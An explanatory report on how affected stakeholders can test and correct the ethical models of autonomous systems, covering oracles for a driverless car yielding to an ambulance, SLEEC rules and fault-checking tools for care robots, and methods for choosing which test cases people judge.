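# How stakeholders correct the ethical models of autonomous systems, and how less powerful groups can take part

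## What is a stakeholder feedback loop for an ethical model?

An autonomous system is a computer-controlled machine or program that makes decisions with little or no human intervention. Examples include driverless cars, care robots and, in the broad sense common in machine ethics, software that rates mortgage applicants. Such a system often favours one person's interests over another's. An *ethical model* sets out how acceptable its choices are, using rules, numerical weights or a function learned from examples. A *stakeholder feedback loop* is a procedure for correcting that model. People affected by the system review specific examples of its behaviour and the model's verdicts on them, and the verdicts they reject are used to revise the model.

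Such a procedure could fill a gap in ordinary engineering practice. In *Trustworthiness by design*, Moreau and Mousavi (2024) observed that developers often specify machine-learning applications by measures of optimisation and efficiency rather than by requirements based on stakeholders' needs. For example, a car tuned for short journeys and few collisions may take no account of the interests of a stranger in an ambulance.

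### A car and an ambulance

*On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making* (Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, 2023) proposes a loop of this kind and explains it with one traffic scene. An autonomous car driving through a city receives a message over a vehicle-to-vehicle link that an ambulance on an urgent call is approaching, along with data on the ambulance's movements. Giving way may help the patient, but it may also mean breaking a traffic rule, hitting the kerb, damaging another vehicle or injuring a pedestrian.

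A *stakeholder* is anyone who builds, regulates, uses or is affected by the system. Moreau and Mousavi list designers, owners, users, third parties and regulators. In the ambulance scene, most of the people at risk are third parties: the patient, the driver in the next lane and a wheelchair user waiting at the crossing. None of them bought the car or had a say in how it drives, so they are *less powerful stakeholders* as this report uses the term.

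The car's driving software is the *system under test*. A *test case* is one concrete version of the scene, with a specific street width and pedestrian position. Running it produces a *trace*, the time-ordered record of what the car sensed and did. An *oracle* is the procedure that passes or fails the trace, here by applying the ethical model. Suppose the car mounts the pavement, lets the ambulance by and stops just short of the wheelchair user, and the oracle passes the trace because nobody was harmed. The wheelchair user may well think the car should have failed. If she objects, the test case becomes a *counterexample* to the ethical model.

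### Once round the loop

The loop starts from an initial ethical model, and Akintunde and colleagues named two sources for it. Engineers can extract rules or utility functions from laws and policies, such as the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI or guidance for a single domain such as driving. Alternatively, stakeholders and experts can give examples of good and bad behaviour, and a learning algorithm generalises from them. The choice affects who contributes first, because if the model comes from published guidelines, the wheelchair user takes part only when it is time to object to it.

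The proposal does not depend on one moral theory. It has a template for each of three, and the user of the tool fills in the values. In the template for deontological ethics, the family of theories that judge an action by whether it follows moral rules, a function Obj assigns a value to each action. The scale can be as coarse as "forbidden, neutral, obligatory", with one step between neighbours, or much finer. The test input α is a sequence of percepts (whatever reaches the car's sensors) and the output a is the last action that the car takes in response. The car passes if

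Obj(ideal action after α) − Obj(a after α) ≤ ε

which means that its action may fall short of the ideal one by no more than a tolerance, ε. Take a ranking on which hitting a person is worse than blocking an ambulance, and blocking an ambulance is worse than denting a car (the paper attaches illustrative numbers to it). A car that blocks the ambulance to avoid a dent fails. A car that blocks the ambulance because moving over would kill or seriously injure a pedestrian passes, since it had nothing better to do.

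In consequentialist theories, whether an action is right depends on its effects, so the function in the second template also takes the state of the environment as input. The oracle scores the whole sequence of actions by a weighted sum of the damage to each party: the car itself, other vehicles, road users and the patient in the ambulance. The weights determine how much each party's damage counts. If the sum leaves someone out, injuring that person cannot change a pass into a fail.

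Virtue ethics looks to the conduct of a good person. In place of that person, the paper uses a "robotic saint", a stored set of situations, each paired with the conduct of an idealised driver. Engineers might learn this set from driving logs, with accidents as negative examples. The car passes if each of its behaviours is within a distance ε of some behaviour of the saint, and each of the saint's behaviours is within ε of some behaviour of the car. An alternative test is whether the car's behaviour gets closer to the saint's as the traces grow longer.

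Somebody has to choose the tolerance, ε, in each template. In *Testing Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides on the same project, Mousavi (2023) proposed taking it from domain knowledge. The choice matters because a stakeholder who rejects a verdict may object to the values or only to the tolerance, and "I disagree" alone does not show which should change.

With a model in place, the loop runs as follows.

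1. A test-case generator uses the ethical model to search the very large space of possible situations. It has two goals. One is to find situations in which the car clearly violates the model. The other is to find dilemmas, in which the available actions have similar ethical standing, because these probe whether the model itself is sound. For the ambulance, the first kind of test might check simply whether the car gives way. In the second kind, giving way would damage another vehicle or hit a road user.
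2. The system under test runs the test cases and produces traces.
3. A conformance analyser, the component that contains the oracle, gives each trace a pass or a fail.
4. Stakeholders receive a selection of the tests, with passes as well as failures among them. The passes are essential. A stakeholder who saw only failures could complain that the model was too strict and would never discover that it was too lenient, which is the wheelchair user's complaint.
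5. Stakeholders mark the verdicts that they reject, and those tests become counterexamples.
6. A learning module adjusts the ethical model to fit the counterexamples, and the adjusted model guides the next round of test generation and the next round of verdicts.

Akintunde and colleagues did not choose a method for step 6, but they pointed to several existing families of methods, including automata learning, neural networks and search-based repair of oracles.

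The model is used in steps 1 and 3, so the same values steer the search for situations to test and decide the verdicts. A concern missing from the model is therefore hard to detect for two reasons. The oracle ignores it, and the generator does not specifically search for scenes that would reveal it. The proposed tests are meant to be diverse, so some should include such scenes by chance, but a stakeholder who can name the missing concern at the outset does not have to rely on chance.

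### When the loop ends

The process can stop when nobody can find another counterexample. Akintunde and colleagues state explicitly that this means the stakeholder agrees with the verdicts, not that the system passes its tests. If the wheelchair user sees twenty traces, the car fails twelve of them, and she accepts all twenty verdicts, the loop has finished, even though the car is as dangerous to her as it was on the first day. She now has an ethical model that reflects her own judgement, and twelve documented failures against it.

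Her agreement is also only as reliable as the selection of traces. If she had seen twenty traces with no pavement in them, she would still have agreed, and the fault would have stayed in the model. This is presumably why the paper says the selected tests should represent the system's overall behaviour from the ethical point of view, but it gives no procedure for checking that they do. It also doesn't prove that the rounds must end, or say how many a person might have to go through.

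### Testing, training and setting the rules

The stopping rule makes sense because people's feedback in this loop improves the oracle, not the car. Researchers on automated vehicles use moral judgements in three different ways, and "feedback" can mean any of them.

The first is to test a system, as Akintunde and colleagues do. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), later work by another group, examined decisions in collisions that a car cannot avoid. The group turned general moral principles into metamorphic relations, which served as the test oracle. Each relation states how the system's behaviour in two related tests should compare, without fixing the right answer in either, so the tests don't need a complete ethical model. The group ran them on a driving system in a commercial simulator and reported typical violations. The King's College London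 proposal also mentions metamorphic relations, as a fallback when there are too few examples or stakeholders conflict.

The second use is to train a system. NC State (2025) described work by Michael Pflanzer and colleagues, who collected people's moral judgements of short descriptions of everyday, low-stakes driving situations for use in training the software of autonomous vehicles.

In the third use, the judgements become rules or goals that constrain the system while it operates. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes such a supervisory layer. It represents the reasons of three stakeholders, including the driver, as equations in which satisfaction falls exponentially once the car's behaviour crosses a threshold. For example, following another road user for too long counts against the driver's interest in making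 progress. The equations draw on human-factors research, and an engineer can adjust the thresholds. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024) proposes eliciting society's values and refining them in rounds until they form an explicit goal function for the vehicle.

These differences matter in practice for people with little power. Training and rule-setting need the developer's consent, because someone has to alter the product. Testing needs less, because Akintunde and colleagues designed their framework for black-box systems, whose inner workings the tester cannot see. But as the stopping rule shows, nobody has to act on a correct verdict. Another reason to keep the uses apart is that a developer might train a car on a set of judgements and then test it with an oracle learned from the same judgements. The car may well pass, but anything the judges overlooked will be missing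 from both the training and the test.

An earlier, related idea is "society in the loop", a phrase Ito (2016) took from the researcher Iyad Rahwan. Ito used it to mean that the public, and not only engineers or experts, should train a machine to represent the public's diverse values. He added that the public would also need a way to test and audit the machine's values and behaviour, so his idea combines the first two uses.

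### A separate model for each stakeholder

The ambulance patient and the wheelchair user can watch the same trace and reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken. A single learning module given both sets of verdicts would have to find a compromise or treat one person's answers as noise. Akintunde and colleagues avoided this by letting each stakeholder use the tool separately. Each stakeholder may then end up with a different ethical model, fitted to their own counterexamples and perhaps based on a different moral theory.

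They hoped that stakeholders would understand their own concerns better and bring the test cases to a discussion with others. They did not aim to resolve disagreements. "Your model passes this trace and mine fails it" is a more definite starting point for a negotiation than two general statements about safety. The arrangement also helps a small group because no majority can average its judgement away. However, the stakeholders still have to negotiate a decision, and the small group enters that negotiation with the same power it had before.

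The paper aims to give under-represented stakeholders and "those with less power to scrutinise the design of such systems" a tool that would capture their concerns rigorously and reveal where a system departs from what they find ethically significant. It lists as a challenge the need for participants who are diverse in background and in their relation to the system, and for test cases that make sense to them. But it offers no method of recruitment, no interface and no account of how a person without technical training would read a trace. The architecture diagram labels the human position "Stakeholders / Ethicists", so the loop as drawn could run with a single professional ethicist and no members of the public.

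Akintunde and colleagues called their framework an initial proposal. They reported no study with human participants and no results from a working version, so serving less powerful stakeholders is still only a design goal for the loop. They said they were developing a driving simulation to run the generated scenarios, show stakeholders concrete examples and receive their feedback. Mousavi's slides, from March 2023, present the project as ongoing and credit one illustration to a bachelor's thesis at King's College London. Their illustrative values differ from the paper's, which suggests that both sets were placeholders. The group does not appear to have since published the simulation or any study in which stakeholders used it, though a student thesis or a small workshop paper would be easy to miss.

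## How can people without technical training state a concern and find out what their rule gets wrong?

The wheelchair user at the crossing does best to get her concern into the ethical model from the start. "Cars should look out for people like me" is too vague, because no oracle can check a trace against it. She has to state the concern in a form that a machine can apply, and then find out what her wording permits in situations she did not have in mind.

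Probably the most developed method for this uses *SLEEC rules* (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural), which have the form "when this happens, then do that, unless...". Researchers at the universities of York and Toronto, with colleagues elsewhere, have built a small formal language for writing these rules and several programs that check them for faults.

### From a principle to a rule

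*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) divides the method into five stages and illustrates them with a prototype care robot from the ALMI project. The robot supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It helps the person cook a simple pasta dish and calls emergency support if there is a fire or if it finds the person lying on the floor.

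In the first stage, the developers list what the robot can sense and do. *Events* happen at a moment, like MealTime, which comes from a timer, or CallEmergencySupport, which the robot carries out. *Measures* are values the robot can look up at any time, like userOccupied, which is true when the person is busy with something the robot should not interrupt.

The second stage produces the rules. A group that should include ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users chooses the principles that matter for this robot, such as privacy, autonomy and avoiding harm. A robot cannot sense autonomy, so the group looks for a *proxy*, something observable that can stand in for the principle. In the ALMI example the proxy for autonomy is assent. The robot finds out whether the person agrees to a call, using its speech recognition, and the answer becomes a measure named humanAssents.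 The group then considers what the proxies require of each capability and writes the result down. The rule about meals reads:

`when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`

The "unless" clause, or *defeater*, needs the most care. If its condition holds and it names another response, the robot makes that response instead. If it names none, the rule stops applying. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, used this rule for a robot that helps patients to dress:

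`when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed`

If the patient is half-dressed, the defeater cancels the robot's duty to open the curtains but doesn't forbid the robot from opening them. Many people would assume that it does. To protect the patient, the rule's author has to add a second response after the defeater, `then not OpenCurtain`, with a time limit.

The third stage checks the rules for faults like this one. In the fourth, engineers build the rules into the robot through its training data and through guardrails that block forbidden actions. In the fifth, they verify a model of the robot against the rules. The group can return to an earlier stage at any point. If it still cannot complete a stage, Calinescu and colleagues think the project should stop, and they count cancellation as a good outcome.

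### Faults in a set of rules

A set of rules permits some traces and excludes others. Feng and colleagues defined each kind of fault in terms of traces, so finding a fault means checking whether a certain kind of trace exists.

| Fault | Question | Answer that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | Does any permitted trace trigger this rule? | No |
| Conflict in some situations | Can the system, without having broken a rule, reach a point from which it must break one? | Yes |
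| Redundancy | Could a trace obey all the other rules and break this one? | No |
| Insufficiency | Does any permitted trace contain the behaviour that somebody is worried about? | Yes |
| Over-restrictiveness | Does any permitted trace contain the behaviour that the system is there to provide? | No |

The dressing robot's rules can conflict or be redundant. If one rule requires it to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and another requires it to keep them closed for 40 minutes after the same request, the two conflict whenever the first one applies. If other rules already make the robot signal at once and then open the curtains within 20 minutes, the 30-minute rule is redundant. It would no longer be redundant if somebody changed the 20 minutes to 40.

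Rules that look harmless one at a time can be over-restrictive together. Suppose the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and must leave the user within 15 minutes of calling support. Together, these rules mean the robot must leave within 25 minutes of the fall. The designers in this example wanted it to be able to stay with a frightened patient for half an hour, which the rules make impossible.

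A program called LEGOS-SLEEC answers the questions in the table. It translates the rules and the worrying or desired behaviour into a formula of first-order logic, and a solver searches for a trace, or sequence of events, that makes the formula true. If the solver finds one in an insufficiency check, the program displays a short trace in which the system obeys every rule but the unwanted behaviour still happens. If no trace can make the formula true, the solver produces a proof, and the program uses the proof to highlight the clauses responsible. A second tool, SLEEC-TK, uses a different formal technique to find conflicts and redundancies between pairs of rules.

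An insufficiency check can only test for a concern that somebody has already written in the formal language. If nobody thinks of the half-dressed patient, the check will miss her case. The program's search for conflicts in particular situations is also incomplete. Feng and colleagues restricted it to cases in which one rule directly blocks the response that another requires, so other conflicts may remain even when the program reports none.

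### The person on the floor

Calinescu and colleagues applied these checks to three of the ALMI robot's rules, the meal rule and two about emergencies. The fire rule is `when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`. The fall rule begins in a similar way:

`when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

It continues with a defeater meant to respect the person's autonomy:

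`unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

The two emergency rules conflict. Suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help, so the robot may not call anyone until 12:04. At 12:01 the pasta catches fire and the smoke alarm goes off. The fire rule requires a call by 12:03, so the robot has to break one of the rules.

The other fault is worse. The rule treats an unconscious person like somebody who says no, because "not humanAssents" is true of both. It forbids the robot to call for help during the first four minutes and does not require it to call later. The clause was written to protect her autonomy, but it blocks help in the emergency where she needs it most. Calinescu and colleagues classify this as over-restrictiveness, because the rules prevent the robot from doing something it exists to do.

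Their repair changes the defeater:

`unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive) then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute`

| The person on the floor | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| agrees to a call | call within 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
| refuses | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |
| gives no response | no call for 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |

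The shorter ban settles the conflict with the fire rule because the robot always has at least a minute left to report the fire. The new measure userResponsive deals with the unconscious person, but the robot needs a new ability to supply it, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and using a trained perception system to look for a response. In this case, correcting one clause of an ethical rule means going back to the first stage to add that ability.

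The repaired rule is still open to objections. Someone who groans after a stroke but cannot form an answer might count as responsive and as not assenting. The rule would then forbid a call for a minute and never require one. A deaf user who did not hear the question might count as unresponsive, and the robot would call an ambulance that she would have refused. Someone who clearly refuses is now guaranteed only one minute without a call instead of four, even when there is no fire. Calinescu and colleagues mention elsewhere in the paper that a smoke alarm could override the ban while the robot is running. That seems a better remedy because it would not shorten the ban for ordinary refusals.

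A stroke survivor, a deaf person or an experienced carer could raise these objections without knowing any formal logic, after hearing what the robot would do in each case.

Verification in the fifth stage also finds counterexamples caused by faults in the robot rather than the rule. Calinescu and colleagues imagined that engineers had accidentally let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The verification tool returned a trace in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot abandons the ingredients after three minutes and calls for help after five, one minute too late. The rules are the standard for correct behaviour here, so the engineers have to change the robot, whereas the example of the unconscious person required a change to the rule.

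### What happened when people used the tools

Feng and colleagues reported the main evaluation of LEGOS-SLEEC in 2024. It covered nine systems, including the ALMI robot, the dressing robot, a drone that looks for tree disease, a hospital triage system and a body sensor network for patients. The eight stakeholders were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They worked in small teams to write 233 rules, discuss them and correct what they could by hand. They then met the developers of LEGOS-SLEEC once for each system to go through the tool's findings.

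The analysis took less than a minute per system on a laptop. It found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 insufficiencies that the stakeholders accepted as genuine. These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. It found no rules that conflict in every situation, probably because the manual review had already removed them. The remaining conflicts were hard to spot because each involved two or three rules and depended on particular values of two or three measures, out of 20 or more.

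More than half of the faults were omissions, and 60% of the repairs added a rule. Another 23% refined a rule, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. One of the nine systems makes an autonomous car aware that emergency vehicles have priority, much as in the ambulance scene. One technical and one non-technical stakeholder had written 19 rules for it. The tool found 9 insufficiencies and 4 conflicts in them, and the repairs added 20 rules. If specialists with plenty of time leave that many gaps, a member of the public with one afternoon will leave gaps too, so a program that shows those gaps is worth having.

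The tool also raised six concerns that the stakeholders dismissed as spurious. They blamed these on concerns that had been written too generally. Sorting the genuine from the spurious took real discussion. One question was whether it is bad for a patient to be able to disconnect the sensors that track her health. Patients might well answer that differently from engineers, and none of the eight participants took part as a patient.

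The eight stakeholders were co-authors of the paper. Feng and colleagues kept them apart from the co-authors who developed the tool, but acknowledged that their feedback might still be biased. The stakeholders' reports that the diagnoses were understandable are therefore weaker evidence than the fault counts, which depend less on enthusiasm for the tool. Feng and colleagues left a controlled study for future work.

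*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version less favourably. It too reports eight stakeholders and 233 rules, so it probably covers much the same exercise, although it lists a doctor and one fewer engineer, and counts 40 faults. The participants found the formal language difficult and slow to write. The program did not point out misspelt names or events they had forgotten to define, so they often had to guess what was wrong. When it did find a fault, it printed the value of every measure at every instant, and most of these values were irrelevant to the problem.

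Kolyakov and colleagues added auto-completion, error messages and shorter diagnoses, and tested the new version with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. All four were faster with it, and the psychologist, who had been the slowest, took less than half as long. But each of them used the two versions on different systems, so some of the difference may come from the systems. The new diagnoses helped more with conflicts than with insufficiencies. For an insufficiency, the program lists existing rules that mention the same events as the concern. This was useful when the list was short, but when it had nine rules, the participants were reading almost everything again. This is a problem because insufficiency was the most common fault in 2024 and is the one that matters most to a person who arrives with a concern.

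A program called SLEEC-LLM uses a large language model to explain conflicts between rules (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025, *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*). The program gives the model the rules and the raw counterexample, a string of event names and clock ticks that users would otherwise see. The model describes the scenario in plain language, names the conflicting rules and suggests two repairs. Kleijwegt and colleagues planted faults in two sets of rules and gave two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology 25 minutes for each task. Both groups resolved all four faults with the language model, but without it each ran out of time after resolving two. Participants said the explanations helped, though some of the suggested rules had syntax errors.

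The result is encouraging for such a small study, but the study measured only whether the contradictions disappeared. A repair can make rules consistent by giving up something a person cared about, as the shorter ban in the ALMI example does to the person who refuses help. People who are being timed and shown two ready-made repairs may accept one without noticing what it gives up. A better test would be to ask participants afterwards whether the repaired rules still matched what they had meant.

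### Accessible to whom?

Feng and colleagues wrote that the rule language had "proven accessible to stakeholders without a technical background", with lawyers, ethicists and regulators as their examples. Kleijwegt and colleagues made the same claim, with the same examples. The evidence supports it for such people, given some help. They are professionals who read and write exact language for a living. A care-home resident or a parent scored by a public agency may have neither the training nor the hours, and these studies did not test whether such a person could write a rule. (Recruiting them is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

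In the ALMI project, potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to define the two use cases, the cooking and the emergency call. Calinescu and colleagues do not report that these users and carers wrote or checked the rules. Other stakeholders, whom the paper does not identify, appear to have decided what the robot would do when somebody refused help. Calinescu and colleagues also admit that non-technical stakeholders often ask for things that engineers cannot build, and that engineers miss nuances in the rules. They propose better education for engineers, regulators, lawyers and domain specialists, which would do little to help the resident.

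The language becomes less natural as the systems become more complicated. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) proposed recording each stakeholder's values as goals and translating the goals into SLEEC rules automatically, partly because the goal diagrams are hard for non-technical people to read. In their example, a patient monitored by a body sensor network changes her consent from full to partial monitoring, and one of the generated rules reads `when AchievedApplyConsentPartialTrackingProtocol then not PursuingTrackVitalsOutdoors`. A patient is unlikely to recognise her own wish in this rule, and the paper reports no trial with patients.

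The approach does help her, however, by recording the principle, proxy and source behind each goal. She could dispute the wording of a finished rule without this record, but with it she can also dispute the choice of consent as the proxy for autonomy, which is where the problem started in the ALMI example.

Even if the language were perfectly readable, there would be a second barrier, because a rule can mention only what the system can sense or do. Suppose the wheelchair user writes that the car shall pull over when an ambulance approaches, unless there is a pedestrian on the pavement, in which case it shall stop in its lane. If the car's cameras fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, the exception will not apply when she is on the pavement, and the rule will not protect her. If the developers' list contains no measure for pedestrians on the pavement, she cannot write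 the rule.

Missing vocabulary is a common problem. In the 2024 evaluation, repairs needed 15 new events or measures across seven of the nine systems. A new measure takes one line to write, but the product may need a new sensor to support it, and Calinescu and colleagues name technical and financial infeasibility among the reasons for cancelling a project. More sensing also intrudes on the people near the machine, because a robot that checks whether somebody is responsive has to watch and listen to her. The method lets stakeholders send the developers back to add a capability or remove an intrusive one, but the developers decide what is feasible.

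Measures also impose sharp cutoffs on matters of degree, such as how dressed a patient is. The language allows numbers and scales, but a rule still either applies or doesn't. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) proposed representing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This may better match how people think about such cases, but it could easily make the rules harder for them to check.

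Some concerns cannot be written as SLEEC rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which proposes a way to enforce such rules while a system runs, explains that they govern responses to particular circumstances and do not change the system's overall objectives. A resident who would rather have a human carer than a better-behaved robot cannot express that as a rule with a trigger and a response.

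The traces are more promising than the rules for people who will never learn the language. Almost anyone can judge a situation such as "You have fallen, you do not answer, and the robot calls nobody", and the stakeholders in 2024 particularly liked how short the traces were. An analyst could write the rules, run the checks and show the resident only the traces. The analyst would then have considerable power over what the resident sees and how her objection becomes a clause. The resident could guard against a bad translation to some extent by asking to see the same situation again after the rules are repaired.

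### Starting from scenarios or from a list

The SLEEC tools require that somebody already has a concern to formalise. Two other methods focus on identifying concerns, and neither requires participants to write anything formal.

*EETAS* (Menon, Carta and Foerster, 2022) describes a workshop game for developers, prospective users, regulators and members of the public. The developers first describe the planned system in ordinary language. Teams then receive cards with principles on them, such as "System maintains data privacy" or "System obeys human commands", and blank cards for adding their own. Each team invents scenes in which two principles conflict. For example, a user might tell an assistive robot not to remind her about her medication today because she doesn't want to take it. Obeying her would conflict with protecting her long-term health.

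Teams invent scenes with the help of a list of guidewords, borrowed from a method that safety engineers use to look for hazards. They take a principle and ask what would happen if the system applied it too much, not enough, uniformly, inconsistently or unequally. "Unequally" might lead a team to think of the deaf user who cannot hear the robot's question. The teams then swap scenes and work out the conditions under which they would accept different balances between principles, for example if users knew about the balance in advance. They earn points for each scene in which they can make at least two balances acceptable. A physical model with sliding bars shows how giving more weight to one principle leaves less for another.

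The game helps people discover concerns, which LEGOS-SLEEC does not do, and its scenes could become concerns for LEGOS-SLEEC to check. But the scoring rewards teams for finding conditions under which a trade-off becomes acceptable, so a participant who thinks no condition would make a scene acceptable earns no points for saying so.

The pilot study had fewer than 20 participants, recruited mostly through contacts of the University of Hertfordshire. 93% had a background in design and 43% in robotics. People outside robotics rated their understanding of ethical trade-offs at 2.6 out of 5 before the workshop and 3.8 after it, while ratings from those in robotics rose from 3.4 to 4.2. These are self-ratings, the second taken straight after an enjoyable exercise, and Menon and colleagues claimed only an indicative trend. To save time, they also left out the guidewords and told the teams to use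 only the eight printed principles, so the parts of the game most likely to bring out an unexpected concern remain untested. The robot existed only as a written description, so the workshop did not change any design.

Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, started from a list and asked people what it lacked. They want an automated vehicle to choose its actions by a goal function, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum:

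U(x) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Here x is a state of the world, each Aᵢ is an attribute such as physical harm or arrival time, uᵢ converts the attribute into a utility, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. As with the sum of damage in the ambulance scene, anything missing from the list has no effect on the result. Gros and colleagues drew their first list from biomedical ethics. They then showed 100 people a series of traffic scenes, some life-threatening and some routine. In one, an empty vehicle with failed brakes approaches a crossing where a cashier and a lawyer are walking. Participants rated each attribute's relevance from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings. They could add an attribute after every scene and at the end.

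When asked whether the list was complete, the participants split 51 to 49. Their suggestions led the researchers to add environmental harm (damage to animals, nature and property) and energy efficiency. Neither has an equivalent in biomedical ethics, so the researchers' source would not have supplied them. This is direct evidence that an open question, answered in no more than a sentence of the participants' own words, can recover something a careful expert list missed.

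The study also bears on the wheelchair user's case. In the life-threatening scenes, perceived vulnerability had the third-highest mean rating (3.55), after physical harm (4.61) and psychological harm (3.69). Participants explained that a disabled person may be less able to get out of the way. But they could rate vulnerability because Gros and colleagues had already put it on the list. The participants were students and university staff aged 18 to 34, recruited on campus. The paper gives their age and gender but not whether any had a disability.

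An attribute's overall score is its highest average rating in any relevant scene, so one that matters only at pedestrian crossings can still score well. But each average includes every participant, so an attribute that matters to only a few people can score low. If three of the hundred participants used wheelchairs and gave an attribute a 5 while everyone else gave it a 1, its average would be 1.12. The paper doesn't say how many people have to suggest an attribute before it joins the list. It reports that the most common answer was the surroundings of a crash, which led to the new category of environmental harm. Gros and colleagues refused to drop any attribute for a low score, partly because it could still be relevant, and left that decision to the legislator.

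## Which test examples should people be asked to judge?

A plain-language trace is worth showing to a care-home resident only if her verdict on it could make a difference, and there are always far more traces than she has time to judge. In one problem described below, engineers have to decide which of 20 places on an electricity network should get a small local generator. That decision alone allows 2²⁰ layouts, a little over a million, and a person might judge fifty in a free afternoon.

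A program that picks the fifty examples can look for the two kinds that the testing loop targets, which are dilemmas and plain violations of the ethical model, such as a car that fails to move over for an ambulance on a wide, empty road. It can also look for whatever example would reveal most about a particular person's values. Suppose the wheelchair user has already said that a car may hold up an ambulance for five seconds to stay a metre away from her. Asking her about a one-second delay would waste her time, because her answer is predictable from the first, whereas she could answer either way about a thirty-second delay.

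The best type of example depends on the purpose of the session. A participant can show violations to the developer, but nearly everyone agrees about cases like the wide, empty road, so judging them won't change the ethical model. Dilemmas test the model where it is more likely to be wrong. Informative examples are best for building a model of the participant's values from scratch, but the program chooses them to suit a learning algorithm, and some will seem pointless to the participant.

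### Searching for violations and dilemmas

Akintunde and colleagues propose to find violations and dilemmas by *search-based testing*. The program starts with a batch of random scenes, simulates the car in each one and scores the scene by how close it comes to a violation or dilemma. It keeps the best-scoring scenes, makes small changes to them, such as narrowing the street or moving a pedestrian a metre closer, combines features from different scenes, and runs the new batch. After enough rounds, it should have scenes that random sampling would rarely produce.

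For a violation, the score could be how many seconds the car delays the ambulance when the car has room to move. A dilemma needs more than one score. The program measures how close each scene is to making the car block the ambulance and how close it is to making the car hit somebody, then searches for scenes that are close to both. Several standard algorithms can search for many objectives at once.

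Such a search can easily return fifty near-copies of one bad scene. Akintunde and colleagues would therefore measure how evenly the tests spread over the possible scenes, and check that they cover the possible conflicts, for example every pair of conflicting actions. The three duties in their ambulance example (towards people, ambulances and other cars) make three pairs. Ten duties would make 45 pairs, and judging one example of each would take most of the afternoon.

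### Choosing the next comparison

To learn a person's values, researchers often use *pairwise comparisons*, questions that show two situations and ask which is better. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a study of kidney allocation. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependants and has waited five years for a kidney. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependants and has waited one year. Each would gain 25 years of life. The participant's choice gives some evidence of how they weigh dependants and waiting time against work. In *active learning*, an algorithm uses the answers so far to pick the next question, in the hope of needing fewer questions.

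*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to testing autonomous systems. It uses two Gaussian processes to keep facts and values separate. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an output for any input and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is small near inputs the model has data for and grows with distance from them.

One Gaussian process, g, predicts measurable outcomes y from a scenario x. It learns from test runs. The other, h, predicts how highly a person values those outcomes. Nobody can report such a value as a number, so h learns from pairwise comparisons, on the assumption that

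P(she prefers y₁ to y₂) = Φ((h(y₁) − h(y₂)) / (√2 λ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and λ sets how noisy her answers are. The probability is one half if she values the two outcomes equally, and close to one if she values y₁ much more.

To pick the next pair of scenarios, the program looks for the two that together maximise

V(x) = I(gₓ; y | D) + E[ I(h_y; z | D) + E[h_y] ]

- I(gₓ; y | D) is the information that running scenario x would add about measurable outcomes, given the data D so far. It is large for scenarios unlike any that the program has tried.
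- I(h_y; z | D) is the information that a judgement z on the outcomes would add about the person's values. It is large where her answer is hard to predict for lack of evidence.
- E[h_y] is the value that she would be expected to give the outcomes. It draws the search towards scenarios that she would probably prefer.

The outer E averages over the outcomes that g considers likely, because the program has to choose the scenario before it has run it.

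### A worked case: generators on a power grid

The main test problem is a standard model of an electricity network with 30 connection points. A scenario consists of 40 numbers: 20 say whether each site has a local generator, and 20 set limits on reactive power, which helps to keep the voltage steady. From these the simulation calculates four outcomes: how even the voltage is, what the design costs, how well it serves under-served or rural places ("priority coverage"), and how resilient it is. Parashar and colleagues scored each design by its priority coverage minus half of its cost. Here are two invented designs, in arbitrary units:

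| Design | Priority coverage | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 6 | 4 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Cheap | 4 | 1 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |

A stakeholder with this score picks Rural. Her answer raises the estimated value of coverage, so E[h_y] shifts the next pair towards designs with generators in under-served places. A stakeholder who cares mainly about cost picks Cheap, and her next pair comes from the cheaper designs. Parashar and colleagues simulated two stakeholders much like these. The best design had high coverage and high cost for the one who cared about coverage, and low coverage and low cost for the other.

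The method is meant to work this way, but many of the cost-minded stakeholder's comparisons will involve designs that do little for rural households, so she will have fewer chances to notice what those households lose through the savings. The two information terms work against this, but only while the models remain uncertain.

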